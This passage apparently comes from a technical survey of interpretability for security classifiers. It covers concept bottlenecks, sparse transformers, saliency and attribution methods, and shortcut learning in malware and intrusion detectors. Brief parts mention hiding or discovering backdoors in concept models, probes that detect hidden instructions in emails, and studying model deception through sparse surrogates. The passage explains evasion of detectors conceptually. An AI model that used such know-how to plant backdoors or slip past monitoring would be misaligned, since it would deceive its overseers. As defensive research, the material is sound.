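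I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's version of the concept, Ĉ, reveals more about the correct verdict, Y, than the true concept label, C, does. In another form, the model's version of one concept carries extra information about a different concept.

Leakage undermines the main reason a security reviewer would want a bottleneck. A phishing detector might encode the sender's mail software in the decimal places of its time-pressure estimate. The reviewer would see a sensible weight on time pressure, while the model relied on something an attacker could easily change. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes much of the hidden information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts could reveal a good deal about the data. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025)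 argues that the usual training does not create a true bottleneck.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes leakage as a kind of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts affect neural networks in general, and that some leakage is useful because concept lists are rarely complete. A model restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy, whereas a leaky one can stay accurate and still respond properly to corrections. This defence is reasonable for a tool that helps people identify birds, but weaker for a model that somebody has to approve before release, because Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct the reasoning of any model with an incomplete list. Some designs leak much less than others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that two tests showed no sign of leakage in its own design, and that an earlier design,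 which passes on continuous concept values, leaked strongly.

### Attacks on the concepts

An attacker can also change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) tried to do this by altering images too slightly for people to notice, so that the model would no longer detect certain concepts. On digits, birds and knee X-rays, they erased between 62% and 67% of the concepts they targeted in jointly trained models, and between 44% and 56% in sequentially trained ones. An analyst who used the concepts to decide how to respond would be acting on false reasons. Sinha and colleagues reduced the success rates to 18%, 23% and 1% on the three datasets by including altered images in the training data.

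Earlier studies had disagreed about whether a bottleneck protects the verdict itself. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to differences in what the attacker changes. They used an image generator that let them either shift the whole picture slightly or switch individual concepts on and off. Under deliberate attack, bottleneck models resisted slight shifts better than ordinary classifiers did, but were worse at resisting changes to individual concepts. A criminal who rewrites a phishing email to remove the time pressure is changing a concept in this way. The study used only generated images and did not test the usual attacks on individual pixels, so the result may not carry over to email or malware.

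There is less evidence on backdoors. *Birds look like cars* (2025) suggests that named concepts could make backdoors much easier to discover, since a reviewer can compare each concept with the input. But attackers can also use the concepts to hide a backdoor, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence against backdoors triggered by a combination of concepts.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

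Concept bottlenecks suit tasks whose relevant concepts can be listed in advance, which is much harder to do for a language model. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each neuron has many connections, and one concept may be spread over several neurons that also have other functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simplified the connections by forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections over which a concept can be spread. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

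Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of internal parts, that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that the model was using it.

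The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One internal value signals an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, a component that moves information between positions uses the first value to find the opening mark, then copies the second value to choose the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two such signals in 10 words or symbols average 0.2, but in 100 they average 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would make the model omit the second bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused errors in the sparse model by putting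 unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

This is the closest that weight-sparse networks have come to a security benefit. Researchers read a mechanism, predicted an attack from it and found that the attack also worked on models they had not read. But a missing bracket is a minor failure. The researchers also spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. The work does not establish whether a reviewer would find a deliberately hidden backdoor.

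Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way and suggest aiming for the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the size limit and the computing requirements as obstacles.

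Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. They propose using the bridges to study narrow but important behaviour in large models, such as deception. A sparse model used this way is a surrogate, so researchers would need to test how faithful it is to the large model.

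*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models at several levels of sparsity to measure how much conclusions about circuits depend on how the circuits are found and compared. A security reviewer would need to know the extent of this dependence before accepting a circuit as a full account of a behaviour.

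### Why robust training makes gradients clearer

For an image classifier, the input gradient measures how sensitive the model's score is to a very slight change in each pixel. Displayed as a picture, it is a type of saliency map. Maps from ordinary networks often look like random noise. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues noticed that maps from adversarially trained networks picked out features that people would recognise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits them with being the first to observe this.

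Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion attacks. For each training image, the algorithm finds the small change δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to cope with it:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

A toy linear classifier shows why adversarial training makes a saliency map less noisy. Suppose one pixel is +1 in pictures of cats and −1 in pictures of dogs, and has a weight of 1. The 1,000 background pixels each average only +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, and have weights of 0.1. On a typical cat, the strong pixel adds 1 point to the score, and the background pixels together also add 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.05 can lower the score by 0.05 points through the strong pixel and by 5 points through the background pixels. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the background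 weights, and the strong pixel stands out in the map.

In 2019, Christian Etmann and colleagues gave a geometric explanation for why images that are harder to push across a classifier's decision boundary also have gradients that resemble them more. For a linear classifier with weights w and no constant term, the distance of an image x from the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, and the same formula measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image. The relationship is only approximate in neural networks.

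The noisy map of an ordinary network is as accurate as the clear map of a robustly trained one, since both give the model's exact response to tiny changes in the input. The noise may reflect a real reliance on scattered background pixels. Robust training makes the map clearer by changing what the model uses.

In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez tried a more direct method, input-gradient regularisation. It adds a penalty for large input gradients to the training loss L, giving the objective L + λ‖∇ₓL‖², so that a tiny change to the input has little effect on the model's error. The classifiers became harder to fool, and their gradients became easier to interpret. However, the penalty applies only at the training images, and a model can still be very sensitive a short distance away from them.

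Clear gradients do not depend on one particular training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in models made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. But clear gradients do not guarantee robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that models trained against very weak attacks had clear gradients without being highly robust.

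Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether training classifiers to have readable gradients makes them more robust. The classifiers became significantly more robust, and better-aligned gradients brought more robustness. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's robustness by training it to have readable gradients. A reviewer who receives a finished model with clear saliency maps still has to attack it to find out how robust it is.

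## How post-hoc explanation methods work and how far they can be trusted

The input gradient of a neural network is a post-hoc explanation, but it describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A malware analyst usually asks about larger changes, such as whether a detector would still have flagged a file without a particular string. To address such questions, black-box methods feed the model altered inputs and record its outputs, so an auditor can apply them to a detector that runs on somebody else's servers. White-box methods also use the model's parameters.

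### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, a black-box method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one decision with a local surrogate, a small linear model that imitates the detector near a single input. It makes several hundred copies of a flagged file x and deletes a random selection of features from each, usually by setting them to zero. The detector f scores every copy x̃ᵢ. LIME then finds the linear model g that best reproduces the scores:

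minimise over g: Σᵢ π(x, x̃ᵢ) · (f(x̃ᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ))²

The weight π is larger for copies that more closely resemble the original. The output lists the features with the largest coefficients in g. A large positive coefficient on a string means that copies containing it tended to score higher than copies without it.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argue that two of LIME's assumptions often fail on security data. LIME assumes that the detector is roughly linear near the input and that features act independently. But a deep network's behaviour may change sharply within the range of the copies, and the meaning of a byte of machine code depends on the bytes around it. Their own method, also called LEMNA, deletes features as LIME does but fits a mixture of K linear models:

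y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ·x + εₖ), with Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S for each k

Here πₖ is the share of each linear model in the mixture, βₖ holds its coefficients and εₖ is random error. The constraint, known as fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ, so LEMNA tends to select features in groups. In a product review, it would pick out "not worth the price", while LIME might pick out only "not".

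To fit the mixture, LEMNA starts with a guess, assigns each copy to one of the linear models, refits each model to the copies assigned to it, and repeats until the models stop changing. It then takes the linear model that best matches the detector near the original input and lists its largest coefficients.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a PDF malware detector and on a network that finds where functions begin in machine code. They set S to 0.0001 for the machine code and to 10,000 for the PDF features, which depend on each other much less than the bytes of machine code do. In one case, a function began just after a run of bytes with the value 90, an instruction that does nothing. LEMNA identified the last of these bytes as the main reason for the network's verdict. An expert would find this plausible, because compilers often put such filler between functions. Guo and colleagues report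 that LEMNA matched both networks more closely than LIME did.

### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features and the winnings are the change in the detector's score. A feature's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the score, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

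Suppose a detector outputs 0.1 for an app with neither of two features, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. If A comes first, it adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.6. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. The Shapley value of A is the average of its two contributions, (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45, and that of B is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. They sum to 0.8, the full change from 0.1 to 0.9.

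An analyst can conclude that the two features together account for the change and that A has the larger average share. But if the malware's author removed A, the score would fall by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2, not by A's share of 0.45. The features add only 0.2 and 0.1 when each is alone, and the remaining 0.5 appears only when both are present. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.5 equally between them, and the analyst cannot tell from the result that any of the change came from the combination.

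A detector that simply adds the two contributions would get the same attributions:

| Features in the app | Detector that responds to the combination | Detector that adds the features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.45 and 0.35 |

If both detectors flag apps that score above 0.4, an attacker can evade the one that responds to the combination by removing either feature, but the additive one will still flag the app. The attributions also describe only the detector, so a shortcut unrelated to malware would be assigned 0.45 if the detector relied on it as heavily as on A.

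Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of features, or more than a million scores for 20 features. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, includes faster ways to estimate the values. One of them, KernelSHAP, works like LIME but uses weights that make the fitted coefficients Shapley values.

LIME and KernelSHAP can disagree because of their weights alone. On the detector that responds to the combination, a version of LIME that used only the original app and the copies missing one feature would give coefficients of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. KernelSHAP would give 0.45 and 0.35, because its weights make the linear model match the detector exactly when all the features are present and when none are. Both results are correct. LIME's coefficients are the effects of removing one feature, but they sum to 1.3, so they cannot be shares of a change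 of 0.8.

### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a detector's score rises by 0.1 for each suspicious system call up to ten calls and then stays at 1. For a program that makes 20 such calls, the gradient is zero, although the calls account for the entire score.

Integrated gradients, a white-box method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by starting from a baseline input x′, often all zeros. It moves from the baseline to the real input x in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

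φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

With a baseline of zero calls, the gradient is 0.1 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so it averages 0.05. Multiplying this average by 20, the difference in calls, gives the calls an attribution of 1.0. With a baseline of ten calls, the gradient is zero along the whole path, so the attribution is 0. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the program with one that makes no suspicious calls and the second with one that makes ten, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

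In malware detection, a value of 0 often means that a feature is absent from the file. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients always gives such a feature an attribution of zero, because its value equals the baseline. If a missing digital signature raised the detector's malware score, the attributions would not reveal it. SHAP also has a baseline, usually a sample of the training data, which supplies values for the features that the method treats as absent.

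Two related white-box methods pass the score backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues to the input, keeping the total the same at every layer. DeepLIFT does this with the difference between the input's score and that of a reference input.

### Copying the whole model

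A global surrogate imitates the detector on all inputs. To extract a decision tree, a developer runs the detector on a large set of files and trains a small tree to predict the detector's verdicts instead of the files' true labels. The developer then measures how often the tree and the detector agree on files the tree was not trained on.

A high rate of agreement between a surrogate tree and the detector can be misleading. If the detector flags 1% of files, a tree that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time. Measuring agreement separately on flagged and unflagged files is a better check, but it still covers only the kinds of file in the sample, and attackers look for unusual ones. A reviewer studying the tree may find a weakness that the detector does not have, or miss one that it does have. Any weakness found in the tree therefore needs to be tested on the detector.

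An auditor without access to a detector's parameters can also train a surrogate, a second neural network, on the detector's outputs and apply white-box explanation methods to it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared the ten most important features for the surrogate with those for the original. They overlapped by about 70% for an Android malware detector and about 55% for a PDF malware detector. Surrogates of the Android detector with different numbers of layers shared about 85% of these features with each other, more than they did with the original, so agreement among several surrogates is weak evidence about the model they imitate.

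### Reading a network's activations

A linear probe reads one property from the activations, h, of a single layer of the network. To train it, a researcher fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

gives the probability that the property is present. With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, z is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples that it was not trained on.

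Suppose a language model sorts emails into folders, and a probe is trained to detect, from the model's activations, whether an email contains hidden instructions. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. If every later layer multiplied the relevant activation by zero, the probe would work just as well, but the activation would have no effect on how the model sorts the emails. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies hidden instructions, such as length, if most of the training emails with hidden instructions were long.

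Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations. One way is to remove the part of h that the probe reads:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w

The probe then gives the same answer for every email. If the model's behaviour changes too, the model was using something in that direction, although the edit may also have removed other information that overlaps with the property. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may ignore the property or hold a second copy of it elsewhere. Gao and colleagues relied on similar evidence when they disabled a circuit and performance on its task collapsed. If a probe only has to raise an alarm in a running system, reliable detection matters more than whether the model uses the property.

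### Comparisons on security classifiers

Testing an explanation is difficult because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Madsen and colleagues separate tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model from tests of whether it is useful to people, and report that there is no consensus on how to measure either. More abstract explanations tend to be easier to understand, but may reflect the model less accurately.

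Most of the tests by Warnecke and colleagues were of faithfulness and practicality. They rebuilt four neural networks from published designs. One detected malicious Android apps, using Drebin's features and data. Another read the bytecode of 2,123 Android apps, the third detected malicious files among 10,000 PDFs, and the fourth looked for vulnerabilities in 39,757 snippets of C and C++ code. They compared six explanation methods on six criteria:

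- Accuracy: how quickly the network's score for its original verdict falls as the tester deletes the features that the method ranks highest.
- Sparsity: how few features get a large attribution, since an analyst can check only a few.
- Completeness: whether the method gives a meaningful result for every input.
- Stability: whether repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
- Efficiency: how long an explanation takes.
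- Robustness: whether an attacker can change the explanation independently of the verdict.

The table gives averages over the four networks for the criteria that Warnecke and colleagues measured as numbers.

| Method | Score remaining as top features are deleted (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 s |
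| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 s |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP when the model's parameters are available, and LIME otherwise. These white-box methods give the same explanation on every run because they contain no random step. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP delete features at random, and on the bytecode detector less than 5% of their top 50 features were the same from one run to the next. LEMNA took about an hour to explain the largest app.

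The three random methods also failed on completeness. They can explain a verdict only if some of the altered copies get the opposite verdict. Deleting a few suspicious features often makes malware look harmless, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. On the detector with Drebin's features, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. An analyst who wants to know why a detector let a file pass may therefore get no explanation.

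LEMNA did worse than LIME in the deletion test on all four networks, including a PDF detector rebuilt from the one Guo and colleagues used. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because Warnecke and colleagues fitted three linear models where Guo and colleagues had fitted six. The deletion test also has a weakness, because a file with its main features set to zero may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason.

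Warnecke and colleagues judged that none of the six methods did well on robustness, but they relied on published attacks and did not run their own tests. Most of those attacks were designed for images and would be harder to carry out on yes-or-no features.

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) ranked the methods differently in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. Using 20,000 alert groups from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology, half of them important and half irrelevant, they trained a neural network that classified more than 99% of the test alerts correctly. They compared four explanation methods on 2,000 alerts. The analysts named the five features they considered most informative, such as how often a signature fires each day.

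| Method | Correlation between attributions and the effect of deletions | Change in the explanation after a small change in the input (lower is better) | Share of the analysts' five features in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 0.0008 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.421 | 0.362 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.025 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.176 | 0.177 | 34% |

DeepLIFT was best on five of the six measures used by Kalakoti and colleagues. Integrated gradients came last on one of their two faithfulness measures, the correlation, and second on the other. It had been the most accurate method for Warnecke and colleagues, but they deleted the top features in order, while Kalakoti and colleagues deleted random groups. Warnecke and colleagues had left out DeepLIFT partly because it is closely related to integrated gradients, yet the two methods ranked far apart on these alerts. A SOC choosing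 a method should therefore test the candidates on its own model.

Agreement with analysts is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. A network may classify alerts accurately using features that no analyst would choose, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the analysts. A developer checking whether the network relies on shortcuts needs to see that disagreement.

### When the methods disagree

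Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order, or a feature that counted towards the verdict in one explanation and against it in another. They did not worry about differences in the numbers themselves, which have different meanings in LIME and SHAP. Warnecke and colleagues give a security example, in which they used integrated gradients and LIME to explain why a network had flagged a code snippet containing a buffer overflow. Integrated gradients highlighted a call that fills a block of memory, while LIME counted that call as evidence against a vulnerability and highlighted a different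 call.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six explanation methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put less than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP correlated at 0.90 when the features were image regions. But when the features were single pixels, the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, correlated at only 0.001.

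Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On data about criminal defendants, gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs often disagreed. In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 0 has a gradient of 2, because raising its value by 1 would raise the score by 2. The gradient multiplied by the input is 0, because the feature currently contributes nothing to the score. The gradient is therefore more useful to an attacker planning to add the feature, and the product to an analyst explaining the current score.

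Few people resolve the disagreement this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make the results less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, so agreement produced by training is poor evidence of faithfulness.

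A single method can also rank features differently after a developer retrains the model. In Drebin's data, the function that sends text messages and the permission to send them usually occur together, so two equally accurate networks might rely mainly on different ones. A faithful ranking would then put the function first for one network and the permission first for the other, while a stable ranking would keep the same order for both. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves such a pair unranked.

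Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. The average can help a developer decide which features to collect, but it is less useful to an analyst investigating an alert, because only one of those models raised the alert.

### Checks with randomised models

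An explanation can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A saliency map that reflects what the model has learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained models on images with shuffled labels. These models memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their explanations should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

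Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map after the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model.

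With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which still contains the bird. But the signs of the attributions changed almost at once, and their correlation with the original map fell to zero. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake the map from a partly random network for a real explanation.

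*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed its modified tests, which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore not enough to reject a method for every task. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong features.

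### What attributions cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods can fail at the basic task of telling how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, a term Warnecke and colleagues use differently, here means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

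A detector with one feature shows how the failure arises. Suppose it scores 0.1 for a program with no network connections and 0.9 for one with 20. With zero connections as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.8, the difference between the two scores. The score may still be rising at 20 connections, or it may have peaked at 15 and be falling. In the second case, malware could lower its score by opening more connections, but the attribution is 0.8 either way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem can occur with any number of features. A model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution, because changes to the model far from the input can move the attribution to any value.

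Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to judge which of two behaviours a model has. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where each term is the analyst's worst success rate over all the models with one of the behaviours. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and so does equally well.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the analyst cares about, which is nearly always true. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Most neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and SHAP and integrated gradients give correct answers on them.

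A worst case over all possible networks might rarely occur in networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

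Some questions still have reliable answers. The gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the analyst wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If it can, each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five queries have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). If it can't, the queries will never indicate that it can. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

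Their proof applies to features that vary continuously, and they note that it extends to features with more than a few possible values. Many malware features are only present or absent, so an analyst can test whether feature A decided a verdict by deleting it and running the detector again. For the detector that responds to the combination of A and B, the new score is 0.2, which the analyst could not have learned from the Shapley value of 0.45. Testing all pairs of 1,000 features, however, takes about 500,000 runs, and testing all groups of three takes about 166 million. Feature attributions can still help an analyst choose which combinations to test first.

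## Debugging models that learned the wrong features

A developer who compares explanations of many decisions may find that a model relies on a shortcut. Such a model can do well on standard tests and still fail in real use, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In security, an attacker may also be able to add or remove the feature that the model relies on with almost no effort.

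Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found a shortcut of this kind in Android malware detection. Researchers often draw apps from a large public collection. Most apps in it come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A detector can therefore score well by recognising which store an app came from.

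To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Drebin's features on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It detected 96.4% of the malware. When they repeated the experiment with malware from Google Play, the classifier detected 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was among the five features that best identified harmless apps. A malware author could add that address to an app without changing what the app does.

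### The debugging loop

Developers look for shortcuts by explaining many decisions, because a strange feature in one explanation may be an accident. They group the explanations to see which features dominate, then work out how the training data could have made those features predictive. To test this, they change the data or remove the feature, retrain the model and evaluate it on data from a different source. Accuracy on test data from the original source can fall even when the repair succeeds, because those data probably contain the same shortcut.

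*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes the full debugging cycle for a detector of brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another. The researchers generated harmless and malicious traffic on a university campus, trained four kinds of model on it and tested them on traffic between commercial cloud services. They explained the models mainly with Trustee, a tool that fits a small decision tree to a model's predictions.

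All four models had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on the training data and between 0.56 and 0.66 on the cloud traffic. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct. The extracted trees all began by checking whether a packet's time to live was at most 63. The time to live starts at a value set by the sending computer and falls by one at each router. The campus network's layout gave nearly all the harmless machines there the same value, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack. LIME and SHAP also ranked time to live first in all 100 decisions the researchers checked.

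The researchers then generated new traffic from a more varied set of machines. The models switched to a second shortcut, the limit on incoming data given in the server's first reply, which should be only weakly related to an attack. For the third dataset, the researchers made the attack program open a new connection for each password and added more varied harmless traffic. The table gives the scores on the cloud traffic, including those after the researchers removed the second shortcut from the data instead of generating more.

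| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Second dataset without the shortcut feature | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| TabNet, a neural network for tables | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Dropping the feature worked almost as well as new data for the two neural networks but made both tree-based models worse. The tree-based models may have found other features that reflected the same data-collection artifact. Collecting more data in the original way, without using the explanations, gave scores of only 0.67 to 0.82 after two rounds.

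The researchers consulted the cloud scores between rounds when deciding what counted as a shortcut, so a network they had not yet consulted would have been a stricter final test. Their explanations of the final models showed no obvious shortcut, but the models' scores still depended on which attack program was used. When the researchers switched to a different password-guessing program, the average score fell to about 0.85, mainly because the models missed attacks. Training on traffic from both programs raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96.

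### A vulnerability detector that relied on punctuation

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes in the use of machine learning. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 90% at least partly, and shortcuts were clearly present in 20%. The second figure may be too low, because the reviewers often could not tell whether a model used a shortcut if its developers had not tried to explain its decisions.

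They then examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities, on the same code snippets that Warnecke and colleagues used. The vulnerabilities in this dataset come from writing too much into a buffer, which is a block of memory with a fixed size. They read a sample by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes appeared almost entirely in safe code. Of 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in safe snippets.

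Arp and colleagues next used LRP to find the ten most important tokens, or pieces of code, in each training snippet, and counted how often each token made the top ten. A placeholder for a number did so in 70.8% of snippets and an opening bracket in 61.1%. Brackets are common in both safe and vulnerable code, so they should be little help in predicting whether a buffer can overflow.

This list was hard to interpret by itself, but two other findings strengthened the case. VulDeePecker's preparation step replaces numbers with placeholders and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which made it impossible to tell in some snippets how big the buffer was or whether the data would fit. A linear model that counted runs of up to three tokens also detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, which had 18 times as many parameters. A model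 limited to such short runs cannot track what a program does, so a high score on this dataset is poor evidence that a network has learned to track it.

Comparing a complex model with a very simple one is an easy way to look for shortcuts. On a recording of the Mirai botnet spreading through a network, Arp and colleagues detected 99.6% of malicious packets just by checking for unusual numbers of packets in each ten-second window. Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, detected 88.2% at the same false positive rate of 0.1%. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier that uses only word counts also does well on the usual tests for vulnerability detection. It also argues that people often cannot judge whether a function is vulnerable without seeing code outside it.

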